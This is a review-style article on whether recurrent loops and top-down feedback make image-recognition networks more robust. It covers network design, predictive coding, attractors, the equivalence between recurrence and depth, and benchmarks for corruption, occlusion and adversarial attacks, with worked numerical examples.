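# Recurrence and top-down feedback as a source of robustness in vision models

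## Recurrent vision networks and how robustness is measured

A recurrent vision network is an artificial neural network that recognises images and contains loops, so that what it has already computed about an image influences what it computes next about the same image. Most image-recognition networks are feedforward, meaning that signals pass through them once, from input to output. The visual cortex of people and monkeys has many loops, formed by connections within each area and from later areas back to earlier ones. People also cope well with fog, blur and objects half hidden behind a fence, and many researchers suspect that the loops help them do so. If so, adding loops to an artificial network should make it more robust, meaning that it still classifies images correctly when they are noisy, partly hidden or deliberately altered to mislead it.

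### One pass through a convolutional network

A digital image is a grid of numbers, with one per pixel for a grey picture and three (red, green and blue) for a colour one. A convolutional network, the design used in most of the research on this question, processes the grid in layers. In the first layer, a small filter, often three pixels by three, slides over the image. At each position, the network multiplies the nine pixel values by nine weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. The results form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge.

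Each layer has many filters and produces a map for each one. The next layer's filters take all of those maps as input, which lets them respond to combinations such as corners and curves. Between layers, the network usually shrinks the maps, for example by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block, so later units summarise a larger patch of the picture. A final readout turns the last maps into one score per category, and the category with the highest score is the network's answer. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed during recognition.

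Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a small network of this kind. It takes greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels containing digits, and has two layers of 32 filters each and a readout with ten outputs, for a total of 9,898 learned parameters.

### What the loops add

A lateral connection feeds a layer's previous output back into the same layer. Top-down feedback carries the output of a higher layer to a lower one. Loops need a before and an after, so a recurrent network runs in time steps, each of them one round of updating all the layers while the image stays in place. In the networks of Spoerer and colleagues the update is, in slightly simplified notation:

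$$h_l(t) = f\big(B_l\,h_{l-1}(t) + L_l\,h_l(t-1) + T_l\,h_{l+1}(t-1) + b_l\big)$$

Here $h_l(t)$ is the state of layer $l$ at step $t$, and $h_0$ is the image. $B_l$, $L_l$ and $T_l$ are the weights on the bottom-up, lateral and top-down inputs, $b_l$ is a constant, and $f$ is the nonlinear operation that removes negative values (these networks also normalise the result). A layer's new state depends on the layer below, its own previous state and the previous state of the layer above. At the first step there are no earlier states, so the lateral and top-down terms are zero. The weights are the same at every step.

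For a network with three layers, running for two steps, the inputs arrive as follows.

| | Layer 1 receives | Layer 2 receives | Layer 3 receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | the image | layer 1 (step 1) | layer 2 (step 1) |
| Step 2 | the image, layer 1 (step 1), layer 2 (step 1) | layer 1 (step 2), layer 2 (step 1), layer 3 (step 1) | layer 2 (step 2), layer 3 (step 1) |

Step 1 is a feedforward pass. At step 2, layer 1 filters the same pixels again, this time with a signal from layer 2, which has already combined information from a wider area. Layer 3's output from step 1 reaches layer 2 at step 2 and could not influence layer 1 until step 3.

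If the six layer states in the table are placed in a row, in the order the network computes them, every connection points forward. This is called unrolling, and van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, stress that it turns any recurrent network that runs for a finite time into an equivalent, deeper feedforward network in which many connections are copies of one another. They define computational depth as the longest path from input to output, counted in successive connections and nonlinear transformations. Leaving out the readout, the three-layer network has depth 3 without loops. Over two steps, it has depth 4 with lateral connections alone and depth 5 with top-down feedback between neighbouring layers, because a signal can go up, return to the layer below and go up again. Each further step adds one transformation in the lateral case and two in the top-down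 case. Adding loops therefore also makes a network deeper, and a gain in robustness might come from the depth.

The field has no single convention for time steps. In *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, by Tugsbayar, Li and colleagues (2026), signals advance only one area per step, so the fourth area in the visual hierarchy receives nothing until step four. Ten steps in one paper may therefore mean much less processing than ten in another. Models also differ in how feedback enters a layer. In the equation above, feedback is added to the layer's other inputs, so it can switch a silent unit on or an active one off. In the main version of the model by Tugsbayar and colleagues, the top-down signal is a multiplier that never falls below one, so it can amplify a unit that the input already drives but cannot activate one that gets no input from below.

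### B, BL, BT and BLT

The four standard patterns take their names from the letters in the equation. B is the plain feedforward network, with only bottom-up connections. BL adds lateral connections, BT adds top-down feedback, and BLT adds both. In the digit networks, each added set of connections has 9,216 weights (3 × 3 × 32 × 32). BT adds one set, since only the first layer has a hidden layer above it, for a total of 19,114 parameters. BL adds two, for a total of 28,330. BLT adds all three and has 37,546 parameters, nearly four times as many as B.

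### The ventral stream

The brain's nearest equivalent to this stack of layers is the ventral stream, a chain of cortical areas that identifies objects and runs from V1 (the primary visual cortex) through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). According to *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*, neurons in V1 respond to edges at a particular angle, some neurons in V4 to the curvature of an object's boundary, and those in IT to more complex shapes over larger parts of the scene. Signals take time to travel along this pathway. In the human brain scans reported in *Characterizing Spatiotemporal Population Receptive Fields in Human Visual Cortex with fMRI*, responses peaked after roughly 50 to 110 milliseconds in V1 and 70 to 170 in V4. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) argued in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* that a largely feedforward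 cascade is enough for rapid recognition, which is the main rival to the idea that loops matter.

The anatomy of visual cortex is consistent with a substantial role for feedback. In *Anatomy of hierarchy*, Markov, Vezoli and colleagues (2013) traced connections in macaque cortex and found that feedback pathways are more numerous than feedforward ones and cross more levels, although the feedforward ones are stronger. In *A direct interareal feedback-to-feedforward circuit in primate visual cortex*, Siu, Balsor and colleagues (2021) showed that some feedback loops are very short, with V2 neurons forming synapses directly onto the V1 neurons that project to V2.

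The role of feedback signals is less settled. A common view is that feedforward input drives a neuron and feedback mostly turns its response up or down. Papale, Williford and colleagues (2025) built this view into an artificial ventral stream in *Modulatory feedback determines attentional object segmentation in a model*. Mouse recordings in *Direct cortical feedforward and feedback pathways differentially shape visual responses* (Vasile, Oude Lohuis and colleagues, 2026) loosely fit it. Feedback was associated with stronger multiplicative changes and feedforward activity with stronger additive ones, but both pathways were linked to both excitation and inhibition.

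Predictive coding is the theory that higher areas predict the activity of lower ones and that the errors in those predictions correct the higher areas. It can describe how a network processes an image or how it learns, but only the processing account bears on whether loops help with a foggy or half-hidden picture. During processing, the weights stay fixed while predictions travel down and errors travel up, changing the network's activity over several steps after an image arrives. During learning, a network could use the same errors to change its weights, in place of the usual training algorithm, backpropagation. A network that learned by predictive coding can still classify in a single pass, and one trained by backpropagation can still use predictive loops.

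### Corrupted images

A corruption is a degradation of an image, such as noise, blur or fog, that is not designed to fool the model. The standard test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It takes the validation photographs from ImageNet, a recognition benchmark with 1,000 categories, and applies 15 types of corruption, from sensor noise and motion blur to snow and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity each. Researchers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how a network handles degradations it has not seen before.

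Fog hides more than a change of brightness does, so raw error rates for different corruptions are hard to average. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early deep network. If $E_{s,c}$ is a model's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 types, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. A network that misclassifies 60% of foggy images where AlexNet misclassifies 80% gets 75 for fog.

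The mCE reflects general accuracy as well as robustness, because a network that is better at everything also makes fewer mistakes in fog. ResNet-50, a much deeper network than AlexNet, had an error rate of 23.9% on clean images against AlexNet's 43.5%, and an mCE of 76.7. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also compute a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error first and so measures only how much the corruptions increase it. By that measure, there was no progress from AlexNet to ResNet, and robustness seemed if anything to have declined. When a recurrent network also beats its feedforward rival on clean images, a lower mCE may likewise reflect better general accuracy rather than greater robustness.

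### Hidden objects

Occlusion tests cover part of an object and usually report accuracy against the percentage hidden. This percentage is a rough measure because it doesn't show which part is covered. Covering half of an elephant reduces accuracy much more if that half includes the trunk. The percentage also differs depending on whether it is calculated from the object's area or the whole image.

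The way an experimenter hides parts of an object also matters, because results from deletion and occlusion are not interchangeable. Many studies delete or fade out parts of the picture, which only removes evidence. A real occluder adds its own edges and textures, which a network can mistake for parts of the target. Spoerer and colleagues therefore covered their digits with 10, 30 or 50 random fragments of other digits. In a separate task, several whole digits overlapped and the network had to identify all of them. They cite earlier experiments on people in which deleting parts of an object lowered accuracy more than occluding them did, and changed the brain's early electrical response.

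### Adversarial attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a particular model err. Corruption tests measure average performance over degradations that don't depend on the model, while adversarial tests measure performance under the worst change found within a fixed limit. This limit is usually ε (epsilon), the most that any single pixel value may change.

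Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change the red, green and blue values of every pixel by up to eight levels, or about 3% of the full range. A value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust models, sets the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and at 4/255 for ImageNet.

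Changes this small work because they add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a unit that simply takes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs with average weight size $m$. An attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight changes the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so at 8/255 the sum moves by about 4,700 times the average weight. From this reasoning they derived the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

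$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

The loss $J$ measures how wrong the model's output is for image $x$ with true label $y$. Its gradient shows which direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss, and FGSM moves every value by the full ε in that direction. For a recurrent network, the attacker computes the gradient back through all the unrolled time steps.

FGSM takes one step and assumes that the loss rises linearly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established the standard form of PGD, which often starts from a random point within the budget. At each step, the attack moves each pixel value a little in the direction of the gradient's sign, then brings any value more than ε from the original back within that limit. Mądry and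 colleagues also trained networks on PGD images generated against those networks as they learned. This method, called adversarial training, is still the standard against which other defences are compared.

PGD can fail too, for instance when its step size is wrong or when the model is so confident that the gradient rounds to zero. Croce and Hein (2020) assembled AutoAttack to catch such cases in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, then FAB, which searches for the smallest change that flips the model's answer, and finally Square Attack, which queries the model without using gradients. Across more than 50 published models, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases.

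Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack of a given size. It is an upper bound on the model's true robustness to changes of that size, because a better attack might find changes that this one missed. High accuracy under a weak attack such as FGSM is therefore only weak evidence that a recurrent network is robust.

RobustBench also excludes some models, including those that make random choices or run an optimisation loop while classifying. These features often obstruct the attack without removing the adversarial images, a problem called gradient masking, and the adversarial evidence depends on whether it has occurred. A recurrent network with a fixed number of time steps is fairly easy to unroll and attack. A network that keeps adjusting its activity to reduce a prediction error is closer to the excluded models and may need an adaptive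 attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a perturbation budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors can spot the altered images almost perfectly, and that results on tiny images generalize poorly to larger ones. These objections are a good reason not to treat robust accuracy as a prediction of safety in use, but they matter less when comparing two architectures under the same attack.

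### A fair opponent

A recurrent network has more parameters, is deeper and does more computation than the feedforward network left after removing its loops. A matched control is a comparison network that equals the recurrent network in at least one of these respects. Matching all three is difficult because a feedforward network that copies the whole unrolled layout has the same depth and computation but many more parameters, and if its repeated layers share weights, it is equivalent to the recurrent network.

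A single set of models shows how much the choice of control matters. In *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020) trained a BL network with 28.9 million parameters on ImageNet and compared its clean accuracy with that of several feedforward controls.

| Matched on | Feedforward control | More accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | deeper network, 28.9 million parameters | recurrent (64.4% against 62.7%) |
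| Average computation, with the recurrent network stopping once confident | networks of several sizes | roughly equal |
| Computation, with a fixed number of steps | the same deeper network | feedforward, slightly |
| Depth and computation | unrolled network, 212.7 million parameters | feedforward |

Experimenters can match a feedforward control to a recurrent network's parameter count by adding layers, adding filters or enlarging the filters. In these models, larger filters lowered accuracy below that of the small baseline (56.5% against 58.4%), so beating that control is weak evidence that recurrence helps. Spoerer and colleagues suspect that a parameter mismatch explains a disagreement in the literature. An earlier study found that simple recurrence did not beat feedforward controls, but its simple recurrent networks had only 39% to 45% of the controls' parameters.

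The right match depends on the question. Matching parameters is fair for a brain or a phone with limited room to store connections, and matching computation is fair where time or energy is short. The unrolled control, despite its size, is the informative one for testing whether reusing the same weights does anything that plain depth does not. None of these matches shows whether top-down feedback adds anything to lateral connections, because comparing B with BLT changes both at once. In *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models*, Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of top-down feedback by giving every network lateral connections, adding top-down feedback to only some, and equalising the parameters. They call the networks without top-down feedback "feedforward", though in the terms used here they are BL networks.

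## Why repeated processing might help, and why it might only add depth

A fair comparison can show that a recurrent network copes better with degraded images, but not why. The most developed explanation is that feedback lets a network combine the evidence in the pixels with context from the rest of the picture. Loops might also let a network discount whatever is hiding an object, or pull a disturbed pattern of activity back towards a familiar one. The main objection to all of these ideas is that repeated processing also adds depth, and a deeper network without loops might gain the same benefit.

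### Feedback as inference

Most predictive coding networks descend from the 1999 Rao–Ballard model of visual cortex. Each level holds a set of numbers, $r$, as its current estimate of what caused the activity one level below. At the lowest level, the causes might be edges at particular places, and a matrix of weights, $U$, turns the estimate into a predicted image, $Ur$. The level above sends down a prediction, $\hat r$, of what $r$ should be. The estimate therefore has to fit both the image and the prediction from above, and it usually can't fit both exactly.

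Suppose that both kinds of error follow a bell curve, with variance $\sigma^2$ for errors in predicting the image and $\sigma_{td}^2$ for errors in the top-down prediction. The probability of an error of size $e$ is then proportional to $\exp(-e^2/2\sigma^2)$, and its negative logarithm is $e^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. The probabilities of independent errors multiply, so their logarithms add. For an image $x$, the most probable $r$ is the one that minimises

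$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\lVert x-Ur\rVert^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\lVert r-\hat r\rVert^2}{\sigma_{td}^2}\right]$$

The inverse of a variance is a precision, so $E$ adds up the squared prediction errors, each weighted by its precision. (The full model also penalises large values of $r$ and allows a nonlinear step between causes and image.) To reduce $E$, the network repeatedly moves $r$ a short way down the gradient, with step size $k$:

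$$r \leftarrow r + k\left[\frac{U^{\mathsf T}(x-Ur)}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\hat r-r}{\sigma_{td}^2}\right]$$

The first term uses the transposed weights ($U^{\mathsf T}$) to turn the part of the image that the estimate doesn't explain into a correction for each cause. The second term pulls the estimate towards the top-down prediction. All levels update together, so changing the estimate at one level changes the prediction sent to the level below. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021) points out that if the predictions start at zero, the first step is an ordinary feedforward pass, and later steps refine its result.

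Suppose a single unit receives evidence of 10 from the image, with variance 4, and a top-down prediction of 6, with variance 1. The pulls of the evidence and the prediction on the unit's state $r$ cancel when $(10-r)/4 + (6-r) = 0$, so the best estimate is 6.8. If the state starts at the evidence and the step size is 0.4, the refinement moves it as follows.

| Step | State | Pull from the evidence | Pull from the prediction | Change (0.4 × sum) |
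|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | −4 | −1.6 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 0.4 | −2.4 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 0.6 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 0.7 | −1.2 | −0.2 |

The distance from 6.8 halves at every step. If the true value was 6, the loop removes noise, and the error falls from 4 towards 0.8. If the true value was 10, the initial reading was correct, and the loop introduces an error that grows towards 3.2. The update is the same in both cases because the unit has no access to the true value.

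Whether the loop helps on average depends on how accurate the predictions are. The final estimate is 0.2 times the evidence plus 0.8 times the prediction. If their errors are independent and unbiased, with variances of 4 and 1, the estimate's average squared error is $0.2^2 \times 4 + 0.8^2 \times 1 = 0.8$, compared with 4 for the evidence alone. But if the prediction errors have a variance of 6 and the weights are still based on a variance of 1, the average squared error is back to 4, and with any higher variance the network would do better without the loop.

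The assumption of independence is also unlikely to hold when a network processes a single photograph, because the top-down prediction comes from higher layers that have processed the same noisy pixels. If noise makes a cat look like a dog on the first pass, the feedback will predict dog features, and the lower layers will shift towards them.

The weighting also needs to change with the image. If fog raises the variance of the evidence from 4 to 16, the best estimate in the example drops to about 6.2, and if a sharp picture lowers the variance to 0.25, it rises to 9.2. A network that always assumes a variance of 4 relies too little on its predictions in fog and too much on them when the picture is sharp. The original simulations used constant variances, so worse performance on clean images would be unsurprising. In *Predictive coding explains asymmetric connectivity in the brain*, Khan, Zhong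 and colleagues (2026) found that predictive feedback improved a network's choice of where to grasp an object in noisy images but made it slightly worse without noise.

The original simulations also did not test recognition, so they are not evidence that feedback improves it. They reproduced a property of neurons in early visual cortex, many of which respond strongly to a short bar and weakly to a long one. In the model, this happens because long edges are common in natural images, so the higher level predicts a long bar well and little error remains. Of 32 error units, 28 behaved this way with feedback on, and only five did with it off. This result is evidence about what feedback might do in the brain.

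The case for robustness rests more on the direction of the predictions. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte argue that a network trained only to separate categories will rely heavily on any feature that does so in the training data, even if it accounts for little of the image. Such a feature may be a faint texture that an attacker can easily change or fog can wipe out. A generative model, which predicts the image from its hypothesised causes, has to account for the rest of the picture too. They also argue that it may be easier to learn how objects produce images than to learn the inverse. For example, it may be easier to learn what a cat behind a fence looks like than to learn a direct mapping from all such pictures to "cat".

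### Explaining away

When an object is partly hidden, the network has to work out why some of its features are missing. A mug with no visible handle might be a bowl, or something might be standing in front of the handle. Evidence for one cause makes the other less likely, which statisticians call explaining away. In *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) apply the term to occlusion, where a network that has identified the occluder can account for the odd features without inferring an unfamiliar object.

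Suppose the visible parts of an object make it 80% likely to be a mug and 20% likely to be a bowl. There is also an independent 20% chance that something covers the place where a handle would be. When nothing covers that place, a mug still shows no handle 10% of the time because of the viewing angle, and a bowl never shows one.

| Object | Handle area covered? | Probability beforehand | Chance of seeing no handle | Product |
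|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | No | 0.64 | 0.1 | 0.064 |
| Mug | Yes | 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Bowl | No | 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Bowl | Yes | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.424, and the two mug rows account for 0.224 of that. So if the network detects no handle and has no information about an occluder, the probability of a mug falls from 80% to 53%. If it has detected that nothing is in the way, only the uncovered rows count, and the probability is 0.064/0.224, or 29%. If it has identified an occluder, only the covered rows count, and the probability stays at 80% (0.16/0.20) because the missing handle then carries no information about the object.

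The dependence runs both ways. When no handle is visible, the chance of an occluder is 47%, and learning that the object is a mug raises it to 71%. A loop therefore seems natural, since a network can first identify whatever is easier to recognise, often the thing in front, and use the result when it processes the image again. Kang and colleagues found this kind of computation in recurrent networks but not in feedforward ones, although a deep feedforward network still outperformed most of the recurrent ones.

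An early mistake leads to a large error here too. If the network wrongly detects an occluder in front of a real bowl, it discards its best evidence and gives "mug" a probability of 80%, when the correct figure is 29%.

### Attractors

An attractor is a pattern of activity that a network settles into from many nearby starting points, much as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. The starting points that lead to it make up its basin. If every category had its own attractor, repeated updates would remove the noise from a noisy picture of a cat as long as the network started somewhere in the cat basin.

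The simplest way to guarantee this kind of clean-up is an update that contracts. An update $F$ contracts if, for some factor $c$ below one, it brings any two states $a$ and $b$ closer together by at least that factor:

$$\lVert F(a)-F(b)\rVert \le c\,\lVert a-b\rVert$$

After $n$ steps, a disturbance has shrunk to at most $c^n$ times its original size. With $c = 0.5$, ten steps reduce it to less than a thousandth.

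But an update that contracts everywhere has only one resting state. If the image only sets the starting point, the network ends up in the same state for every image and can't classify anything. It needs several attractors, and nearby states must move apart at the boundary between their basins. For example, the update $h \leftarrow 1.5h - 0.5h^3$ has attractors at 1 and −1, which could stand for "cat" and "dog", and a boundary at 0.

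| Starting state | After 2 steps | After 4 steps | After 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (undisturbed) | 0.43 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 (disturbed by 0.1) | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| −0.1 (disturbed by 0.3) | −0.22 | −0.47 | −0.97 |

The smaller disturbance stays within the basin and has nearly vanished by step 7. The larger one crosses the boundary, and the same update amplifies it from 0.3 to almost 2, giving a confident wrong answer. The gap between the first two rows grows from 0.1 to 0.32 by step 4 before it shrinks, so a network that stopped at step 4 would have amplified even the smaller disturbance.

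This suggests that attractors should help more against noise than against an attacker. Random noise in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image is spread over all 150,528 values, so typically only about 1/388 of its length (one over the square root of 150,528) points in any given direction, including along the shortest path to the boundary. An adversarial perturbation can point almost entirely along that shortest path.

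Most recurrent vision models receive the image at every step. *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex* (Liao and Poggio, 2016) distinguishes such networks from those that receive it only at the start. When a network keeps receiving the image, each image can have its own resting state, so an update that contracts everywhere can still be useful. The contraction removes disturbances to the network's activity, but a disturbance in the image returns at every step and shifts the resting state itself.

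If each step passes on at most a fraction $b$ of a change in the image, the resting state moves by at most $b/(1-c)$ times that change. In the earlier example with evidence 10 and prediction 6, $b$ is 0.1 and $c$ is 0.5, so raising the evidence to 11 moves the final estimate by only 0.2, from 6.8 to 7.0. With $b$ at 0.6 and the same $c$, the shift could be 1.2 times the original change, so a network that settles can still be fragile.

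Training does not automatically produce attractors either. The standard method unrolls the network and adjusts the weights so that the output is right after a set number of steps. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte warn that the activity may drift away immediately afterwards, because nothing in the training specifically favours a stable state. Liao and Poggio likewise say their networks are not guaranteed to converge over long runs, although one they trained to answer at step 10 also did well when they read its answer somewhat earlier or later.

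Researchers can also build attractors into a model by hand. In *A role for recurrent processing in object completion* (2014), a purely bottom-up model did much worse as occlusion increased, and adding an attractor network on top improved recognition. The test was meant only as a proof of principle and used 25 images, so the task may have been closer to recalling a stored picture than to recognising a new object.

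### How strong feedback can be

If feedback is too strong, a network may never settle. Rodríguez, Giménez and Malo (2026), in *Information in a recurrent Retina-V1 network with realistic noise, feedback and nonlinearities*, worked out the limit on feedback strength for a model of early vision. Signals in the model pass from the retina through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay between eye and cortex, to V1. V1 sends feedback to the input of the LGN with strength $c_1$. Each stage adds noise at levels the researchers fitted to human performance in detecting and comparing contrasts.

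For faint signals, they approximate the change in V1 activity $e$ over time as

$$\dot e = C + (c_1 N\Lambda - I)\,e$$

where $C$ is the drive from the image, $N$ is the slope of V1's response, $\Lambda$ is the filtering at the LGN, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which makes activity decay when nothing sustains it. The network is stable if every eigenvalue of the matrix in brackets has a negative real part. With a single channel, $N\Lambda$ is just a number $g$, and the condition becomes $c_1 g < 1$, meaning that a signal must come back weaker than it left after one trip round the loop. Without feedback, every eigenvalue is −1 and the network is safely stable. As $c_1$ rises, the eigenvalues move towards zero.

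Rodríguez and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the input image from the noisy V1 activity. A feedback strength of about 17 gave the best reconstruction, better than no feedback, but the error grew very large when the feedback was much stronger. The strength at which feedback becomes unstable also depends on the image and the noise, so a strength that is stable for one image may be unstable for another.

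They think moderate feedback helps because it reinforces the signal while the noise from different stages partly averages out. This explanation doesn't carry over well to the usual robustness tests, because the noise in their model arises inside the network and changes from moment to moment. Grain in a photograph is the same at every time step, so a loop would reinforce it along with everything else. Their model also reconstructs pictures, which is a different task from recognising what is in them. It gives better evidence that feedback strength has an upper limit, and that the best setting can be well above zero, than it does that feedback makes recognition robust.

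### The same function without the loop

None of the mechanisms so far requires a loop. In the example with evidence 10 and prediction 6, a single unit that weights the evidence by 0.2 and the prediction by 0.8 computes 6.8 in one step. Seven successive layers could perform the seven attractor updates.

Liao and Poggio made the general argument with residual networks, or ResNets, the feedforward design that had recently set records in image recognition. Each block of a ResNet computes a correction and adds it to its input:

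$$h_t = h_{t-1} + K(h_{t-1})$$

Normally each block has its own weights, and $t$ counts blocks. If all the blocks share one set of weights, the same equation also describes a single layer that feeds back into itself, with $t$ counting time steps. The shared-weight stack and the recurrent layer perform the same arithmetic in the same order. When Liao and Poggio trained networks with and without shared weights on CIFAR-10, sharing the weights preserved most of the accuracy with far fewer parameters.

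*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) puts the argument most bluntly. Because any recurrent network can be unrolled into an equivalent feedforward one, no task requires recurrence. On this view, claims that recurrence is necessary confuse what a network computes with how it is built. The paper grants that recurrent networks need less memory (or fewer neurons in a brain), save energy and allow more flexible processing, but it treats these as advantages of implementation.

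I think the logic is sound, and experiments suggest that the equivalence between recurrence and depth matters in practice. In *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks in which one repeated a block of layers and the other stacked separate blocks to the same depth. Across several image datasets, accuracy changed with depth in nearly the same way for both, even where extra depth reduced accuracy. At a depth of 15 on CIFAR-10, a recurrent network with 12 million parameters performed almost exactly as well as a feedforward one with 31 million. The same pattern held for finding paths through mazes, at depths of 8 to 44 layers.

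In a larger test on ImageNet, sharing weights lowered accuracy slightly. A ResNet-50 reached 76.5%, and a version that shared weights wherever the shapes allowed reached 75.1%. All these results come from clean images or mazes, so they don't show whether the two kinds of network also respond similarly to fog or adversarial attacks.

Recurrent networks do not always repeat exactly the same computation at each time step. Many use batch normalisation, which rescales activity using averages gathered during training. Liao and Poggio kept separate averages for each time step, as did Schwarzschild and colleagues, because activity at step 5 has different statistics from activity at step 1. Such a network applies the same filters at every step but normalises activity differently, and it has no averages for steps beyond those it was trained on.

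### What the equivalence leaves open

The equivalence covers the functions a network can compute, but it doesn't determine which one the network will learn. Two networks can give the same outputs on every training image and different outputs on a foggy one, and robustness depends on how a network handles such unfamiliar images. A recurrent network has to apply the same operation at every step. A deep feedforward network could in principle learn to do this at every layer, but nothing in ordinary training pushes it to.

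The restriction should help with tracing contours. Suppose a contour has ten short edges, and each edge after the first can continue straight, bend left or bend right. From a given first edge there are $3^9$, or 19,683, possible contours. A network could store a template for each one, or it could learn one rule about which neighbouring edges belong together and apply it nine times. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte cite a recurrent network of the second kind that was competitive with the best feedforward networks at tracing contours while using far fewer parameters. Liao and Poggio make the more general point that a complicated mapping may be the result of repeating a much simpler one many times.

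It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary photographs. Fewer parameters should mean less overfitting, but van Bergen and Kriegeskorte acknowledge that very large feedforward networks generalise surprisingly well. Also, some useful computations don't repeat. If the tenth stage of recognition needs different operations from the first, forcing them to share weights hinders recognition.

The equivalence between a recurrent network and its unrolled feedforward version also doesn't account for size. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte argue that the most interesting recurrent networks are those whose unrolled versions would be too large to build. A recurrent network can also run longer on a hard image, whereas a feedforward network's depth is fixed.

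Extra steps are most useful where a single pass gives only a rough answer. A feedforward network that maps images directly to causes learns one formula for all images, so its answer for any given image is usually somewhat worse than one fitted to that image alone. Researchers call this difference the amortization gap, and van Bergen and Kriegeskorte compare it to the poor fit of off-the-rack clothes. Iteration can close the gap by adjusting the estimate to the image at hand. The gap should be widest for images unlike the training set, which is the best theoretical reason to think loops help with corruptions in particular. But iteration only finds the best answer under the model, which may still be wrong if the model has no representation of fog, for example.

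### Predictive coding in a single pass

For one common type of predictive coding network, the loop makes no difference at all once training is over. In this type, which *Predictive Coding Networks and Inference Learning* (2024) calls discriminative, predictions run upwards from the image towards the label, with each layer predicting the activity of the next. *PotentialEP* (2026) writes the energy of a network with $N$ layers as

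$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{2}\lVert e_k\rVert^2, \qquad e_k = f_k(h_{k-1}) - h_k$$

where $h_0$ is the image, $h_k$ is the activity of layer $k$ and $f_k$ is the function that predicts it from the layer below. During training, the researcher fixes the output at the correct label. The errors then usually can't all be zero, and the network has to settle on a compromise.

During recognition the output is free, so the network settles to the same activations as a feedforward pass. At rest, a small change in any layer must leave the energy unchanged to first order. The top layer appears in only one term of the energy, so its error $e_N$ must be zero. For each layer below, the same condition gives $e_k = J_{k+1}^{\mathsf T} e_{k+1}$, where $J_{k+1}$ measures how the prediction for layer $k+1$ responds to layer $k$. If the error in one layer is zero, the error in the layer below is too, and so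 on down to the first layer. With no errors, $h_1 = f_1(x)$, $h_2 = f_2(h_1)$ and so on, which is a feedforward pass. *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (2022) proves the same result.

Cardoni and Leroux (2025), in *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation*, trained networks with backpropagation, then used predictive coding to adapt them to rotated or noisy images. They could switch methods because both produce the same kind of network at test time. Any robustness in such a network would come from its learned weights, since running the predictive coding loop until it settles would give the same answer as a single pass.

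The result does not cover the Rao–Ballard model, in which predictions run downwards and must account for the image. A few causes can rarely reproduce every pixel, so some error usually remains when the network settles. In the example with evidence 10 and prediction 6, the state settles at 6.8, where the errors of 3.2 and 0.8 balance when weighted by their precisions. For generative networks of this type, *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning* (2025) suggests running the updates until the activity stops changing, so that well-predicted images finish early and ambiguous ones get more steps.

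## Evidence from human and monkey vision

A sufficiently deep feedforward network can compute anything that an unrolled recurrent one can, so theory alone can't settle whether recurrence makes vision more robust. Many modellers expect a benefit because, in experiments on people and monkeys, the visual system took longer to process hard images and did much worse on them when a second image interrupted that processing.

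### Hard images take longer

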